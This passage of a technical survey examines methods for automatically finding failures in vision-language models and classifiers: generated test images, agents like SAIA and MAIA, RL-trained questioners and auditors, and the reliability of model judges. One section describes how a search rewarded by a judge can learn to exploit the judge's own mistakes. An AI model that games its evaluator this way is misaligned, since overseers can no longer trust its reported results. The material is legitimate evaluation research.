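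A filter can also hide failures if it shares an encoder with the model under test. Suppose a CLIP-based classifier mislabels 20 of 100 valid pictures. A filter that also uses CLIP might remove 10 of those 20 because CLIP doesn't recognise the object, along with 5 that the classifier labelled correctly. The measured error rate is then 10 out of 85, or 12%, instead of 20%.

*Control prompts*, such as "a fly" for "a fly on a flower", cancel out flaws that affect both sets of pictures equally. They don't help when the added detail causes the flaw, as in AMVICC, where DALL·E 3 drew all the general scenes correctly in the repeated runs but not all the specific ones. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests VLMs on altered pictures of familiar things, such as animals and logos, and uses the unmodified pictures as a related control. The VLMs were right on all the unmodified pictures but averaged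 only 17% on the altered ones. Their success on the unmodified pictures rules out a general inability to answer the questions, but people still have to check that each change is visible and correct.

The same study tested whether models do better on pictures from their own developer's generator. It found no substantial advantage, so this kind of bias probably doesn't explain the failures.

Editing a real photograph, as LANCE does, preserves much more of the original scene, but the editor can still change too much or fail to make an unusual change. Many editors also compress and reconstruct the whole photograph, which removes fine detail. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the compressors of three generators and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 73% to about 70%, and from 52% to about 37% when the classifiers could use only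 fine detail. Prabhu and colleagues found that reconstruction hardly affected ordinary classifiers, but it could matter more in a test that depends on texture.

*Rendering* a scene with 3D graphics software avoids most mismatches because the program knows where every object is. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) rendered solar installations and vehicle repairs and asked VLMs to record details such as the reading on a tape measure. On the three questions that also had real photographs, 22 VLMs ranked similarly on rendered and real images, with rank correlations of at least 0.63. *BYO-Eval* (2025) had models count chess pieces in synthetic images and matching photographs, and found close agreement between the two for most models. But someone has to build or obtain every object and setting, so rendering suits a known application better than an open-ended search.

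*Confirmation on retrieved photographs* is the strongest of these checks, because the generator has no influence on the final pictures. It can show that a failure occurs on real photographs, as with the crayfish in nets. But the samples of photographs are usually small, and the search encoder affects which ones appear in them.

Confirmation also starts from failures that the generated pictures have already revealed, so it misses failures in scenes that the generator couldn't draw. A developer can partly make up for this by listing the descriptions for which few or no pictures passed the checks and searching for real photographs of those scenes.

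## Adaptive searches that learn from the model's answers

Metzen and colleagues chose all 1,230 descriptions for their minivan experiment in advance, so the classifier's first answers couldn't change what they tested later. An adaptive search tests a guess about where the model fails, then uses the result to make the next guess. In AdaVision, a person does part of this work, while DASH searches for more images like the ones that fooled the model. In other systems, a language model or a statistical model chooses the next test.

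### Agents that run their own experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presented MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V. MAIA writes short Python programs that call a set of tools, and it sees the results before choosing its next step. One tool finds the 15 ImageNet photographs that score highest for a class, and others generate pictures or edit existing ones. Another has a new copy of GPT-4V describe the pictures with no record of the earlier experiments, so MAIA's current guess can't influence the descriptions.

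MAIA was designed mainly to describe what individual units inside a network respond to. In an exploratory test, it also received the names of ImageNet classes and instructions to find settings in which a standard classifier, ResNet-152, gave the right class a low probability. MAIA found only broad weaknesses, and for some classes, such as flagpoles, it found none.

Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA can favour evidence for its first guess and draw conclusions from too few images. Its image generator may also add a flag to a flagpole that should have none, and its image editor may remove the wrong object. MAIA described the network's units better when the team replaced the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with DALL·E 3, so at least some of its errors came from the tools. The team recommends that a person supervise MAIA.

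Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a step that can catch a false conclusion. Their agent, SAIA, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and looks for features of a picture that raise or lower a model's score for an object. One run, on a model that detects teddy bears, went as follows:

1. After a first round of experiments, SAIA concluded that the model responded most strongly to teddy bears in educational settings.
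2. A separate language model wrote one set of descriptions of teddy bears in such settings and another of teddy bears elsewhere, and an image generator drew them.
3. The tested model scored the pictures. The first set should have scored clearly higher, but the scores didn't follow the prediction. The highest ones went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear.
4. SAIA replaced "educational settings" with child interaction as its leading hypothesis and began a new round of experiments.

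Classrooms often contain children, which may be why the early experiments did not refute the first conclusion. SAIA stops when the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, or after ten rounds. Most runs take two to four rounds. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and a ten-round run costs about $3.

To evaluate SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted preferences, such as a bird detector that prefers beaches. Each combines an existing object detector with a second model that checks for the preferred feature and lowers the score if it is missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted these models' scores better than descriptions from a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. They also did better than the best of ten such agents, so the advantage doesn't come only from making more attempts.

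However, this measure is almost the same as the one SAIA uses to revise its conclusions. In a more independent test, GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the planted preferences. When the preferences were strong, it chose SAIA's description over those of the other methods 59% to 62% of the time. A tie would be 50%, so the improvement is fairly modest.

SAIA had more trouble when a model had two separate preferences. In five models, two features had to occur together, as with a detector that prefers wooden benches on beaches, and SAIA found both in four of them. In another five, either feature alone was enough to trigger the preference, and SAIA found both in only one. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it finds one explanation that works. This limits its coverage, because a real model may well have many unrelated weaknesses.

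On real models, SAIA found that CLIP scores scientists higher when they appear in traditional laboratories and that YOLOv8, an object detector, scores pedestrians higher when they appear near crosswalks. These differences in score aren't necessarily failures. A detector that is 90% confident about a pedestrian at a crosswalk and 70% confident about one elsewhere may still detect both. A developer would need to compare error rates to find out whether the difference matters.

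SAIA also did worse on planted preferences that contradict stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds only to men. Li and colleagues think the likely reason is the language model's own expectations. Test results can correct a wrong guess, but the same language model still makes the next one.

### Training a model to ask hard questions

Jain and colleagues train the model that proposes the tests, whereas the language model in SAIA stays the same from one run to the next. Their *questioner* is a VLM that asks questions about photographs, the *answerer* is the model under test, and the *verifier* is the judge. Only the questioner changes during training. The verifier accepts a question as valid if it is grammatical, makes sense on its own, requires the image and has one clear answer.

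Each question earns the reward

$$R=\lambda_{s}\,(\delta_{\text{emb}}+\delta_{\text{freq}})\,V\,(1-C)-\lambda_{p}\,(1-V)$$

- $V$ is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if it isn't.
- $C$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so only a valid question with a wrong answer earns anything.
- $\delta_{\text{emb}}$ rewards new content. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the question and the most similar earlier question that the answerer got wrong on the same image.
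- $\delta_{\text{freq}}$ rewards new wording. It is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of stored questions, across all images, that begin with the same two words.
- $\lambda_{s}$ and $\lambda_{p}$ set the size of the reward for a failure and of the penalty for an invalid question.

For example, a valid question might begin with "How many" and get a wrong answer. If its closest earlier question has a similarity of 0.6 and four stored questions begin the same way, the two variety terms add up to 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If no stored question began the same way, they would add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. After 99 questions with the same opening, the second term falls to 0.01, so the questioner gains very little from using that opening again.

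The training rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The questioner makes several attempts at the same image, and the program compares each attempt's reward $R_g$ with the others:

$$\hat A_g=\frac{R_g-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If four attempts score 1.4, 0.6, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.57. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives values, called advantages, of about 1.57, 0.17, −0.87 and −0.87. Training then makes the words of the first two attempts more likely and those of the last two less likely, without needing anyone to supply examples of good questions.

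To keep a few lucky attempts from changing the questioner too much, GRPO limits each update. For every word, it uses

$$\min\big(r\hat A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where $r$ is the word's new probability divided by its old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a word from a good attempt brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. A separate penalty keeps the questioner close to a reference model. (The paper prints $r$ upside down, which would make good questions less likely, so this is presumably a misprint.)

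The main experiment used 1,000 photographs from COCO, and the questioner and the answerer both started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. After training, the answerer got 47.6% of the valid questions wrong, compared with 32.2% when the questioner was untrained. The best method without reinforcement learning, ConMe, reached 39.9% by basing its questions on the model's first responses. Gemini 3 Flash, which took no part in this training, judged the results, and people agreed with its verdicts on the answers 75% of the time.

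The questions also became more complicated. Early ones named an object directly, while later ones described it by its position or texture. One question was which traffic light is immediately left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it. Some people would probably need to read that twice, and a wrong answer to such a question may come from misunderstanding the wording as much as from misreading the picture.

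### When a higher failure rate means a narrower search

Jain and colleagues also trained questioners without the variety terms. They measured the range of topics by having a VLM list the skills needed for each valid question, then using a program to group similar skills and drop those with 20 or fewer questions.

| Questioner | Questions that were valid | Valid questions answered wrongly | Skills tested |
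|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 109 |
| Trained with the full reward | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 |
| Trained without the term for new wording | 87.2% | 56.5% | 118 |
| Trained without either variety term | 89.7% | 66.7% | 108 |

Without the variety terms, about 598 out of 1,000 questions written by the questioner would be valid and answered wrongly, compared with 397 under the full reward. But it used a few question templates, such as "How many...", to exploit the same few weaknesses repeatedly. A developer who judged the searches by the number of failures would therefore choose the one that reveals less about the model.

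The number of wrong answers a search finds mostly measures how often it repeats a kind of question the model gets wrong. Two hundred wrong answers to counting questions may all reflect one systematic failure, and fixing that failure could remove them all. A search that finds half as many wrong answers might lead to several separate repairs.

The failure rate also depends heavily on the search settings. It was 64.0% when the wording term compared only the first word of each question instead of the first two, and 42.8% when the questioner wrote four questions per image instead of two. The photographs and the model under test were the same, so none of these figures is the model's error rate on COCO.

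Counting skills is better, but the count includes skills the model has no particular trouble with, as long as enough valid questions require them. The paper's conclusion describes the rise from 109 to 126 skills as 16% more failures, although these are only the skills that the questions test. Writing four questions per image raised the count to 137, perhaps partly because more questions help rare skills pass the cutoff of 20. The count can also disagree with other measures of variety. A questioner trained first on existing benchmarks and then with reinforcement learning wrote the most varied questions as measured by their embeddings, but they tested only 109 skills.

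The result depends on the questioner's ability too. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B had a failure rate of 29.4% against a questioner with three billion parameters and 39.0% against one with seven billion. All the models tested were open and had three to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Questioners this small might find far fewer failures in a leading commercial model.

### Rewarding disagreement between models

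AuditDM, by Liu and colleagues, also trains with GRPO, but its reward comes from disagreement between models rather than from a verifier. Its *auditor* is a copy of Gemma3-4B, an open VLM. Given a photograph, the auditor can write a difficult question, a caption for a new, harder picture, or an instruction for editing the original. Image models then generate the new picture or make the edit.

The model under test and a group of reference models answer the same question about the same picture. The auditor's reward is 1 if the tested model's answer differs in meaning, not just in wording, from the answer the reference models agree on, and 0 otherwise. After 1,000 training steps, the auditor can produce a new test for any photograph in a single attempt, so the compute-intensive part of the search happens only once.

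To measure the benefit of training, Liu and colleagues gave the auditor 20,000 pairs of images and questions and had it produce a new pair from each. They tested PaliGemma2-3B, another small open model, on the new pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers, and people checked the cases where the two models disagreed. PaliGemma2-3B was wrong on 91.1% of the trained auditor's pairs, compared with 21.4% when the same system relied on prompts alone.

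This is strong evidence that training helps the auditor find individual failures, since the answers in this test came from models outside the training loop. But the reward has no term for variety. If every attempt in a group makes the models disagree, each gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0, whether the attempts involve one weakness or eight. Training therefore does little to make an auditor that has found one reliable weakness look for others.

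The auditor found more than 20 types of failure, including errors in reading clocks and comparing sizes, but its success rate doesn't show whether it covered more types than the untrained version. For example, when trained without the variety terms, Jain and colleagues' questioner more than doubled its failure rate but tested about as many skills as before training.

Liu and colleagues also trained auditors to compare two sizes of PaliGemma2. In the resulting tests, the 28-billion-parameter version was worse than the 3-billion-parameter version at counting and recognising colours, and was more likely to report things that weren't there. Small edits to objects unrelated to the question sometimes changed the larger model's answer but not the smaller one's. These results suggest weaknesses worth investigating, but the tests were designed to provoke failures, so they don't show that the larger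 model is worse at counting in ordinary pictures.

### Searching combinations of named conditions

A trained questioner can ask anything, so someone still has to sort the failures it finds into groups. *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) instead starts the search with named conditions, so each failure mode it finds already has a description. Its system, REVELIO, defines a failure mode as a set of conditions, such as a distant barrier in fog, under which a VLM is wrong at least 60% of the time.

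For driving, the researchers listed 30 conditions, which can form about a billion sets. A driving simulator draws each scene, and the VLM must decide whether to stop, slow down or continue. Rules based on the conditions determine the right answer. The system tests five images per set and is limited to 1,000 answers, so it can test 200 sets.

REVELIO's first search method is *beam search*. It tests single conditions, keeps five promising ones, and adds one more condition to each. It then keeps five of the resulting pairs and continues in the same way, up to sets of five. To avoid five near-copies, it chooses the sets one at a time by the value

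$$\mathcal{V}(S)=\tilde f(S)-\lambda\max_{S'\in\Sigma}\frac{|S\cap S'|}{|S\cup S'|}$$

where $\tilde f(S)$ is the measured failure rate of set $S$ and $\Sigma$ contains the sets already chosen at this stage. The fraction is the share of conditions that two sets have in common.

Suppose the search has already chosen "cyclist, fog". The set "cyclist, rain" has a failure rate of 80%, but one of the three distinct conditions across the two sets is shared, so at $\lambda=1$ its value is 0.8 − 0.33 = 0.47. "Barrier, cloudy" has a failure rate of only 60% but shares no conditions with "cyclist, fog", so its value is 0.6 and the search chooses it before "cyclist, rain". Like Jain and colleagues' reward, this formula gives up some failures for variety.

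Beam search builds combinations from conditions that are already dangerous, but a combination's failure rate can differ greatly from what the separate rates suggest. If the effects of an obstruction and a traffic cone were independent, their separate failure rates would imply a rate of 39.7% for the two together, but the measured rate was 5.7%. The search has a bigger problem when two conditions are harmless alone but dangerous together, because it may discard both before trying the pair.

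The second method, *Thompson sampling*, can jump to any untested set. After using half the budget on beam search, REVELIO fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts each set's failure rate and how uncertain that prediction is. The program randomly draws failure rates for all the sets, consistent with these predictions, then tests a set with a high drawn rate and updates the model with the result.

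The program therefore sometimes tests a set with a lower predicted failure rate if that prediction is uncertain. Suppose the model predicts a failure rate of 50% for set A, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 40% for set B, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the two predictions are independent, B will have the higher rate in about 31% of draws. A program that always tested the set with the highest prediction would never test B.

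Chaudhary and colleagues chose a Gaussian process partly because it can represent complicated interactions between conditions. However, they used a "dot-product" kernel, which makes the predicted failure rate a sum of separate contributions from each condition. This Gaussian process can learn that fog and barriers are both risky, but not that they are risky only together. The search can still find such a pair through its random draws, but it can't learn to predict one.

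Beam search and Thompson sampling both found failure modes more often than random choice in the driving tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5% of randomly chosen sets were failure modes, compared with 24% of the sets from beam search and 27% of those from Thompson sampling. For Gemini 3 Flash at its medium reasoning setting, the figures were 1.5%, 6.5% and 10.5%. Unlike most of the evidence on adaptive search, these results include large commercial models.

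With only five images per set, some sets will reach a 60% failure rate by chance, so the researchers retested the ten worst sets from each search on 20 images per set. In the retest, the driving sets found by Thompson sampling had average failure rates between 94% and 100%, depending on the model.

The results were much weaker in a second set of tests, in which VLMs looked for household dangers in generated pictures. The average failure rates for Thompson sampling were between 26.5% and 75%. Some of these searches had found fewer than ten failure modes, so the retest included weaker candidates. But beam search had classed 8.4% of its sets as failure modes of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in the retest the model failed on only 2.2% of the images from the ten worst sets. Chance can't explain such a large drop, so the pictures or questions probably differed between the two runs.

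### Changing the image and the question together

VLTest, by Duan and colleagues, looks for failures that appear only when both the picture and the text change. It starts with an example the model answers correctly, then rewords the text and alters the picture by replacing common visual patterns in a compressed version of the picture. Filters remove most edits that would change the correct answer.

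VLTest tests a change to the picture and a change to the question separately, then together. In one case, the picture showed brown donuts and the question asked for their colour. The model still answered "brown" when VLTest changed only the shading or only the wording, but answered "yellow" when it changed both. Because the model answered correctly on the original and on each single change, a developer can attribute the failure to the combination.

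VLTest also uses the results for single changes to choose which pairs to try first. If an image change causes a wrong answer alone, pairing it with new wording can't show a joint failure. VLTest therefore starts with changes that were harmless separately. In the main experiment, this raised the number of joint failures from 121.9 to 142.3 per 1,000 joint tests. The gain is close to what skipping the useless pairs would produce, so this feedback saves tests but doesn't predict which of the remaining pairs will fail.

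Most joint failures don't involve a special interaction between picture and text. For models that give scores, Duan and colleagues measured how far the right answer was ahead of the wrong one, and predicted the lead after both changes as

$$\tilde\eta_{\text{both}}=\eta_{\text{image}}+\eta_{\text{text}}-\eta_{\text{original}}$$

If the lead is 2.0 at first, 0.9 after the image change alone and 0.8 after the text change alone, the predicted lead after both changes is −0.3, so the two separate losses are enough to explain a wrong answer. If the leads after the single changes are 1.5 and 1.4, the predicted lead is 0.9, so a wrong answer means that the changes together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Only 16.5% of the joint failures were of this second kind.

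An automatic tester can also inflate its results by counting every changed answer as a failure. VLTest found 148,314 answers that no longer matched the original correct answer, but its judge confirmed only 81.7% as failures. In 14.8% of cases, the alteration had changed the correct answer. Counting all 148,314 would have overstated the failures by about 22%. Without the filters, the confirmed share fell to 71.8% in a smaller comparison, so counting every changed answer would inflate results most for generators with weak filtering.

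Even the confirmed failures are repetitive. The main experiment found 85,390 joint failures from 600 combinations of a model and a starting example, an average of 142 each. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 180 by hand and needed only five categories. The most common errors were linking a property or name to the wrong thing (52 cases) and mistaking positions or other relations (46 cases).

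In their main experiment, Duan and colleagues tested BLIP, ViLT, BEiT-3 and PaliGemma, which are small models fine-tuned for particular tasks. They also tested Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two commercial models had between 122 and 194 joint failures per 1,000 joint tests, within the range of the small models. But these rates come from only 38 to 45 starting examples per task for each model, and only 50 joint tests per example. The search for each model also started only from examples it had answered correctly, so the stronger models may have faced harder ones.

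## How far captioners and model judges can be trusted

Most of these pipelines use models for work that people would otherwise do. A captioner describes the images the tested model got wrong, so that a language model can look for a pattern. Other models check whether a generated picture fits its description, whether a question has a clear answer, and whether the tested model's answer is right.

If a captioner invents a detail, the result may be a poor failure hypothesis, but a test on new images can still refute it. A judge that marks a right answer wrong adds a false failure directly to the results, and in an adaptive search this error also affects what the program tests next.

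### Why a good judge can report many false failures

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 of them wrong. A judge catches 90% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones. It flags 45 wrong answers and about 47 of the 950 right ones. Only 45 of the roughly 92 failures it reports, or 49%, are real.

If $e$ is the model's true error rate, $s$ the share of wrong answers that the judge catches and $f$ the share of right answers that it wrongly flags, then

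$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,e}{s\,e+f\,(1-e)}$$

The same judge has much higher precision with a weaker model. If 300 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 270 of them and 35 correct answers, so 89% of its flags are right. A developer who checked a judge on last year's model can't assume that its flags will be as reliable for a better model.

The judge in the first example gives the correct verdict on about 95% of the answers, but so would a judge that approved every answer and therefore found no failures.

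A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, the two would agree on about 40 real failures and only two or three false ones, a precision of 94%. If it repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, precision is only 63%.

### A search can learn the judge's mistakes

An adaptive search makes this problem worse because its reward depends on the judge's verdict. Suppose a questioner can ask simple counting questions or long questions about where things are. The model under test gets 30% of the counting questions wrong, and the judge has the error rates from the first example. The judge flags 30.5% of those answers, most of them correctly.

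The model gets only 10% of the long questions wrong, but the judge often misreads these questions too. It flags 90% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, which is 45% of all answers to the long questions. A search rewarded for flagged failures will therefore move towards the long questions, although they produce a third as many real failures and 80% of the flags are false.

The reward does not distinguish the tested model's weaknesses from the judge's, so the questioner may learn to ask questions that confuse the judge. The judge should therefore be checked on questions from the trained questioner, not only on ordinary questions before training.

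Jain and colleagues penalized invalid questions when they trained their questioner. Without the penalty, the share of valid questions fell from 83.4% to 75.8%. They also used Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking for the rewards and a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, to measure the results. A mistake that only Qwen makes can therefore mislead the training, but it doesn't raise the reported failure rate. Mistakes that both models make also raise the reported rate.

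### What 75% agreement with people shows

Jain and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, collecting five annotations per example. The workers agreed with Gemini on 80% of 2,000 judgments about whether a question was valid, and on 75% of 1,200 judgments about whether the answer was a failure. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement.

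Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two judges will often agree by chance. Scott's pi corrects for this:

$$\pi=\frac{A-C}{1-C}$$

where $A$ is the observed agreement and $C$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several kinds of media, a judge and human annotators agreed on 70.8% of verdicts overall and 66.5% of those about images. Both marked between 50% and 60% of outputs correct, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance, and pi was only 0.41.

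The questioner study allows a rough version of this calculation. If people and Gemini both call about 40% of answers failures, which is near the middle of the rates for the methods compared, chance agreement is 52%, and the 75% agreement on failures gives a pi of about 0.48. If both accept 84% of the questions as valid, chance agreement is 73%, and the 80% agreement on validity gives a pi of only about 0.26. The true values depend on the mix of examples that people saw, but the judge may well be worse at recognising invalid questions than the raw agreement percentages suggest.

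The main result of the study was that training raised the failure rate from 32.2% to 47.6%. Whether a judge this unreliable can support that conclusion depends on where it makes its mistakes. The measured failure rate is

$$F=f+(s-f)\,e$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both questioners, the judge's mistakes shrink the measured difference between them. With $s=0.75$ and $f=0.25$, which gives 75% agreement, the true failure rates would be 14.4% and 45.2%, a gain of about 31 points instead of the measured 15.

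But the judge's errors could also have produced the whole gain. Suppose each questioner wrote 1,000 valid questions, the model got 200 wrong in each set, and the judge flagged 175 of those wrong answers in each. If the judge also flagged 147 right answers in the untrained questioner's set and 301 in the trained questioner's set, the measured rates would be exactly 32.2% and 47.6%. The judge would agree with people on 83% of the first set and 67% of the second, or 75% on average.

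An overall agreement of 75% is compatible with both cases. Jain and colleagues say that their human study confirms the gains are genuine, and a 15-point artefact would require a large change in the judge's behaviour. However, the trained questioner asks longer and more complicated questions, and a judge would probably do worse on those. The most convincing evidence would be separate failure rates for each questioner, based only on human verdicts. About 200 answers per questioner would be enough to estimate the difference to within roughly ten points.

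Smaller differences are much less reliable. Three methods without reinforcement learning had failure rates of 37.0%, 38.4% and 39.9%. A slight change in how often the judge marks correct answers as failures could reverse their order.

### Judges of generated pictures

Hayes and colleagues tested how well judges recognise specific kinds of mistake in generated pictures. They defined 27 kinds, such as wrong counts, misspelled text and distorted limbs, and wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each. Five image generators produced the pictures, and people recorded whether each one contained the mistake.

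Hayes and colleagues' judge, FineGRAIN, uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions. For a prompt that asks for two red apples and three yellow bananas, it writes "how many apples?" and "how many bananas?" A vision-language model (VLM) answers them from the picture, and the language model compares the answers with the prompt. VQAScore, an older measure, instead gives a VLM the whole prompt and uses the probability that the picture fits it. Hayes and colleagues counted a VQAScore above 0.9 as a fit.

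FineGRAIN agreed with people 67.4% of the time on average, and VQAScore 57.7%. The results by kind are more informative when compared with a judge that always gives the more common verdict. That baseline follows from the human labels:

| Kind of mistake | Pictures that people judged correct | Agreement from always giving the more common verdict | Agreement of the tested judges |
|---|---|---|---|
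| Colours on the wrong objects | 84% | 84% | VQAScore: 84% |
| Wrong counts | 0% | 100% | FineGRAIN: near human level |
| Errors in long text | 0% | 100% | FineGRAIN: near human level; VQAScore: under 30% |
| Errors in surreal scenes | 31% | 69% | FineGRAIN: under 50% |
| All 27 kinds | 33% | 67% | FineGRAIN: 67.4%; VQAScore: 57.7% |

VQAScore did best on colours, but a judge that approved every picture would have scored the same. Approving everything could also explain its poor result on long text, where every picture was wrong. FineGRAIN's success with counts and long text is also weak evidence that it judges well, since a judge that rejected every picture in those categories would have been right every time.

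The baseline may be a little unfair to FineGRAIN. Hayes and colleagues say they compared the judges only on prompts that at least one generator got right and at least one got wrong, which would make failures less common than in the full set. But this filter would have removed every prompt about counts or long text, and they report results for both. In a separate test on 750 prompts, three VLMs used as judges agreed with people 74.2% to 76.5% of the time, so the choice of VLM made little difference.

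Hayes and colleagues also found that, for some kinds of mistake, a VLM was more likely to approve a picture if it had seen the original prompt. It is therefore safer for a developer to ask the judge how many bananas it sees than to ask it to confirm that there are three. VLMs often overlooked distorted bodies, and sometimes explained them as optical illusions. One prompt asked for someone striking a drum covered in sand, so a correct picture should show the sand flying up. VQAScore gave 0.909 to the only correct picture and 0.967 to one of the wrong ones, while FineGRAIN identified the correct one.

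A judge's accuracy depends so much on the kind of mistake that the judge, like an image generator, can create a false gap between slices. A model could seem worse at surreal scenes than at colours just because the judge is worse at evaluating surreal scenes.

### Errors that recent judges miss

The judges in FineGRAIN are open models, and stronger ones have appeared since. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 at their highest reasoning settings. They started with good answers to 600 questions about images and good pictures for 750 prompts, then made copies with one error added to each. For example, an answer might mention a statue in a park that has none, or a picture might show shadows that point towards the light. People reviewed the alterations and removed those that were too obvious or that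 shouldn't lower the score, which left more than 4,000 covering 40 kinds of error.

Some judges scored one output at a time, some chose the better of two, and some scored an output with a good one as a reference. Choosing between two was the most reliable method and scoring one at a time was the least. In some conditions the judges missed more than half of the errors. They did worse on pictures than on written answers, and often failed to penalise invented content that contradicted the image. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score. A larger reasoning budget didn't consistently help.

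These miss rates apply to subtle errors, because the reviewers had removed the obvious ones. But the measure for single scores is generous to judges, because it counts an error as missed only if the score stays the same. A judge that gave the damaged version a higher score wouldn't be counted as missing the error.

Missed errors reduce coverage. If a VLM often describes statues that aren't there and the judge accepts them, the search will never report the problem, however many parks it tries. Missed errors also reduce precision when errors are rare. In the example with 50 wrong answers, if the judge catches only half of them and its false alarm rate stays the same, its precision falls from 49% to 34%.

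The most reliable judging format, a choice between two outputs, is hard to use in failure discovery because it requires a good answer to compare with. There usually isn't one for a new question about a new picture.

Model judges can agree with each other but disagree with people. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks from real workplaces, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score written and visual results. On visual results, Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.866 with GPT-5.4's. But in a check of 24 visual results, the correlation between Claude's scores and human scores was −0.259, compared with 0.790 for 24 text results. With so few examples, the true correlation with human scores on visual results could be slightly positive, but it is very unlikely to be close to 0.866.

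### Captioners and judges that work from text

Some systems pass a description to a language model that never sees the image, so the language model can't correct errors in the description. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a similar setup on 250 visual questions. A language model read only the question and a VLM's written reasoning, then inferred the answer. Its answer matched the VLM's 94.3% of the time but was correct only 76.4% of the time. People who read the same text gave the VLM's answer 86.2% of the time.

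A mistake in a convincing caption can pass through the rest of a pipeline, and additional language models working from the same text will probably repeat it. For example, if a captioner tends to mention chairs that aren't there when it describes pictures of tables, a language model could wrongly propose that a classifier fails on tables with chairs.

Whether a false detail in a caption matters depends on the later steps. In VisDiff and the system built by Wiles and colleagues, it mostly wastes effort, because both systems test what the captions suggest. VisDiff compares each proposed property with the images themselves, so an invented chair should score poorly unless CLIP makes the same mistake. Wiles and colleagues tested their captions on newly generated images. If a caption wrongly mentioned a net, adding a net to the description shouldn't have raised the error rate, unless nets also happened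 to cause errors.

An omitted detail does more lasting harm. If the captioner never mentions the net, the language model has no basis for proposing it, and later tests won't recover it. A developer can reduce this risk by having several captioners describe each image, or by asking set questions about the background, lighting and nearby objects. Set questions only help with details that someone thought to ask about.

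### Consensus as the correct answer

Liu and colleagues avoid a single judge by treating the reference models' consensus as the correct answer. This depends on two assumptions:

1. If the reference models agree on an answer, the question is meaningful and answerable.
2. The model under test is rarely right when all the reference models are wrong.

In a manual check of 1,000 question-image pairs where the tested model disagreed with the reference models, the tested model had really failed in 81.3% of cases. Another 11.5% of the questions were ambiguous, with both answers acceptable, and 7.2% couldn't be answered from the image.

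The first assumption is reasonable but far from safe, since nearly one in five disagreements came from a faulty question. The second is harder to assess. The three groups add up to 100%, but none of them covers questions with one right answer that only the tested model gave. Such questions either never occurred in the 1,000 cases or were counted as ambiguous, so they were fairly rare either way.

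A strength of this check is that its questions came from the auditor, which the search had rewarded for causing disagreement. However, the result is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which 91.1% of *all* the trained auditor's pairs counted as failures, because that share should be lower than the share among disagreements alone. The two tests may have used different models or images. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which supplied the correct answers in the main experiment, may also have agreed on some ambiguous questions, which nobody then checked.

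The consensus rule works best when the reference models make unrelated mistakes. If three models each misread 10% of pictures independently, all three will be wrong on only one picture in 1,000. But models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Shown a chair with five legs, all three may answer "four" because chairs usually have four. The rule then marks a tested model wrong for correctly answering "five" and passes one that answers "four".

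Shared errors are especially likely in scenes that contradict expectations. All six VLMs in SABRE scored 10% or less on the part with unexpected objects, so a consensus of such models would be unreliable there. Liu and colleagues built their reference group from PaliGemma2, Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL, leaving out the tested model. The first two families both come from Google, so agreement within the group may be weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated models. The manual check included only disagreements, so it can't measure how many shared errors the method misses.

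### Wrong reference answers

Judges are most reliable when they have a correct answer to compare with. For *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a test on scientific diagrams, three graduate students and a model judge marked answers against a reference. The judge matched the students' majority verdict 97.5% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.937 between the judge and the students, compared with 0.915 among the students.

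This kind of marking mostly compares two texts, so it avoids the visual weaknesses that Khan and colleagues found. But everyone used the same reference answers. If a reference is wrong, as when ImageNet labels a squirrel "pizza", the judge and the students can agree perfectly and still mark a correct answer wrong.

Errors in the reference answers matter more when the model under test is better. If 20 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, a model that gets 200 questions wrong will also be marked wrong on about 16 that it answered correctly, so about 7% of its apparent failures are false. A model that gets only 20 wrong will be marked wrong on nearly 20 more, so about half of its apparent failures are false. A search for patterns in the stronger model's errors may therefore end up describing mistakes in the reference answers.

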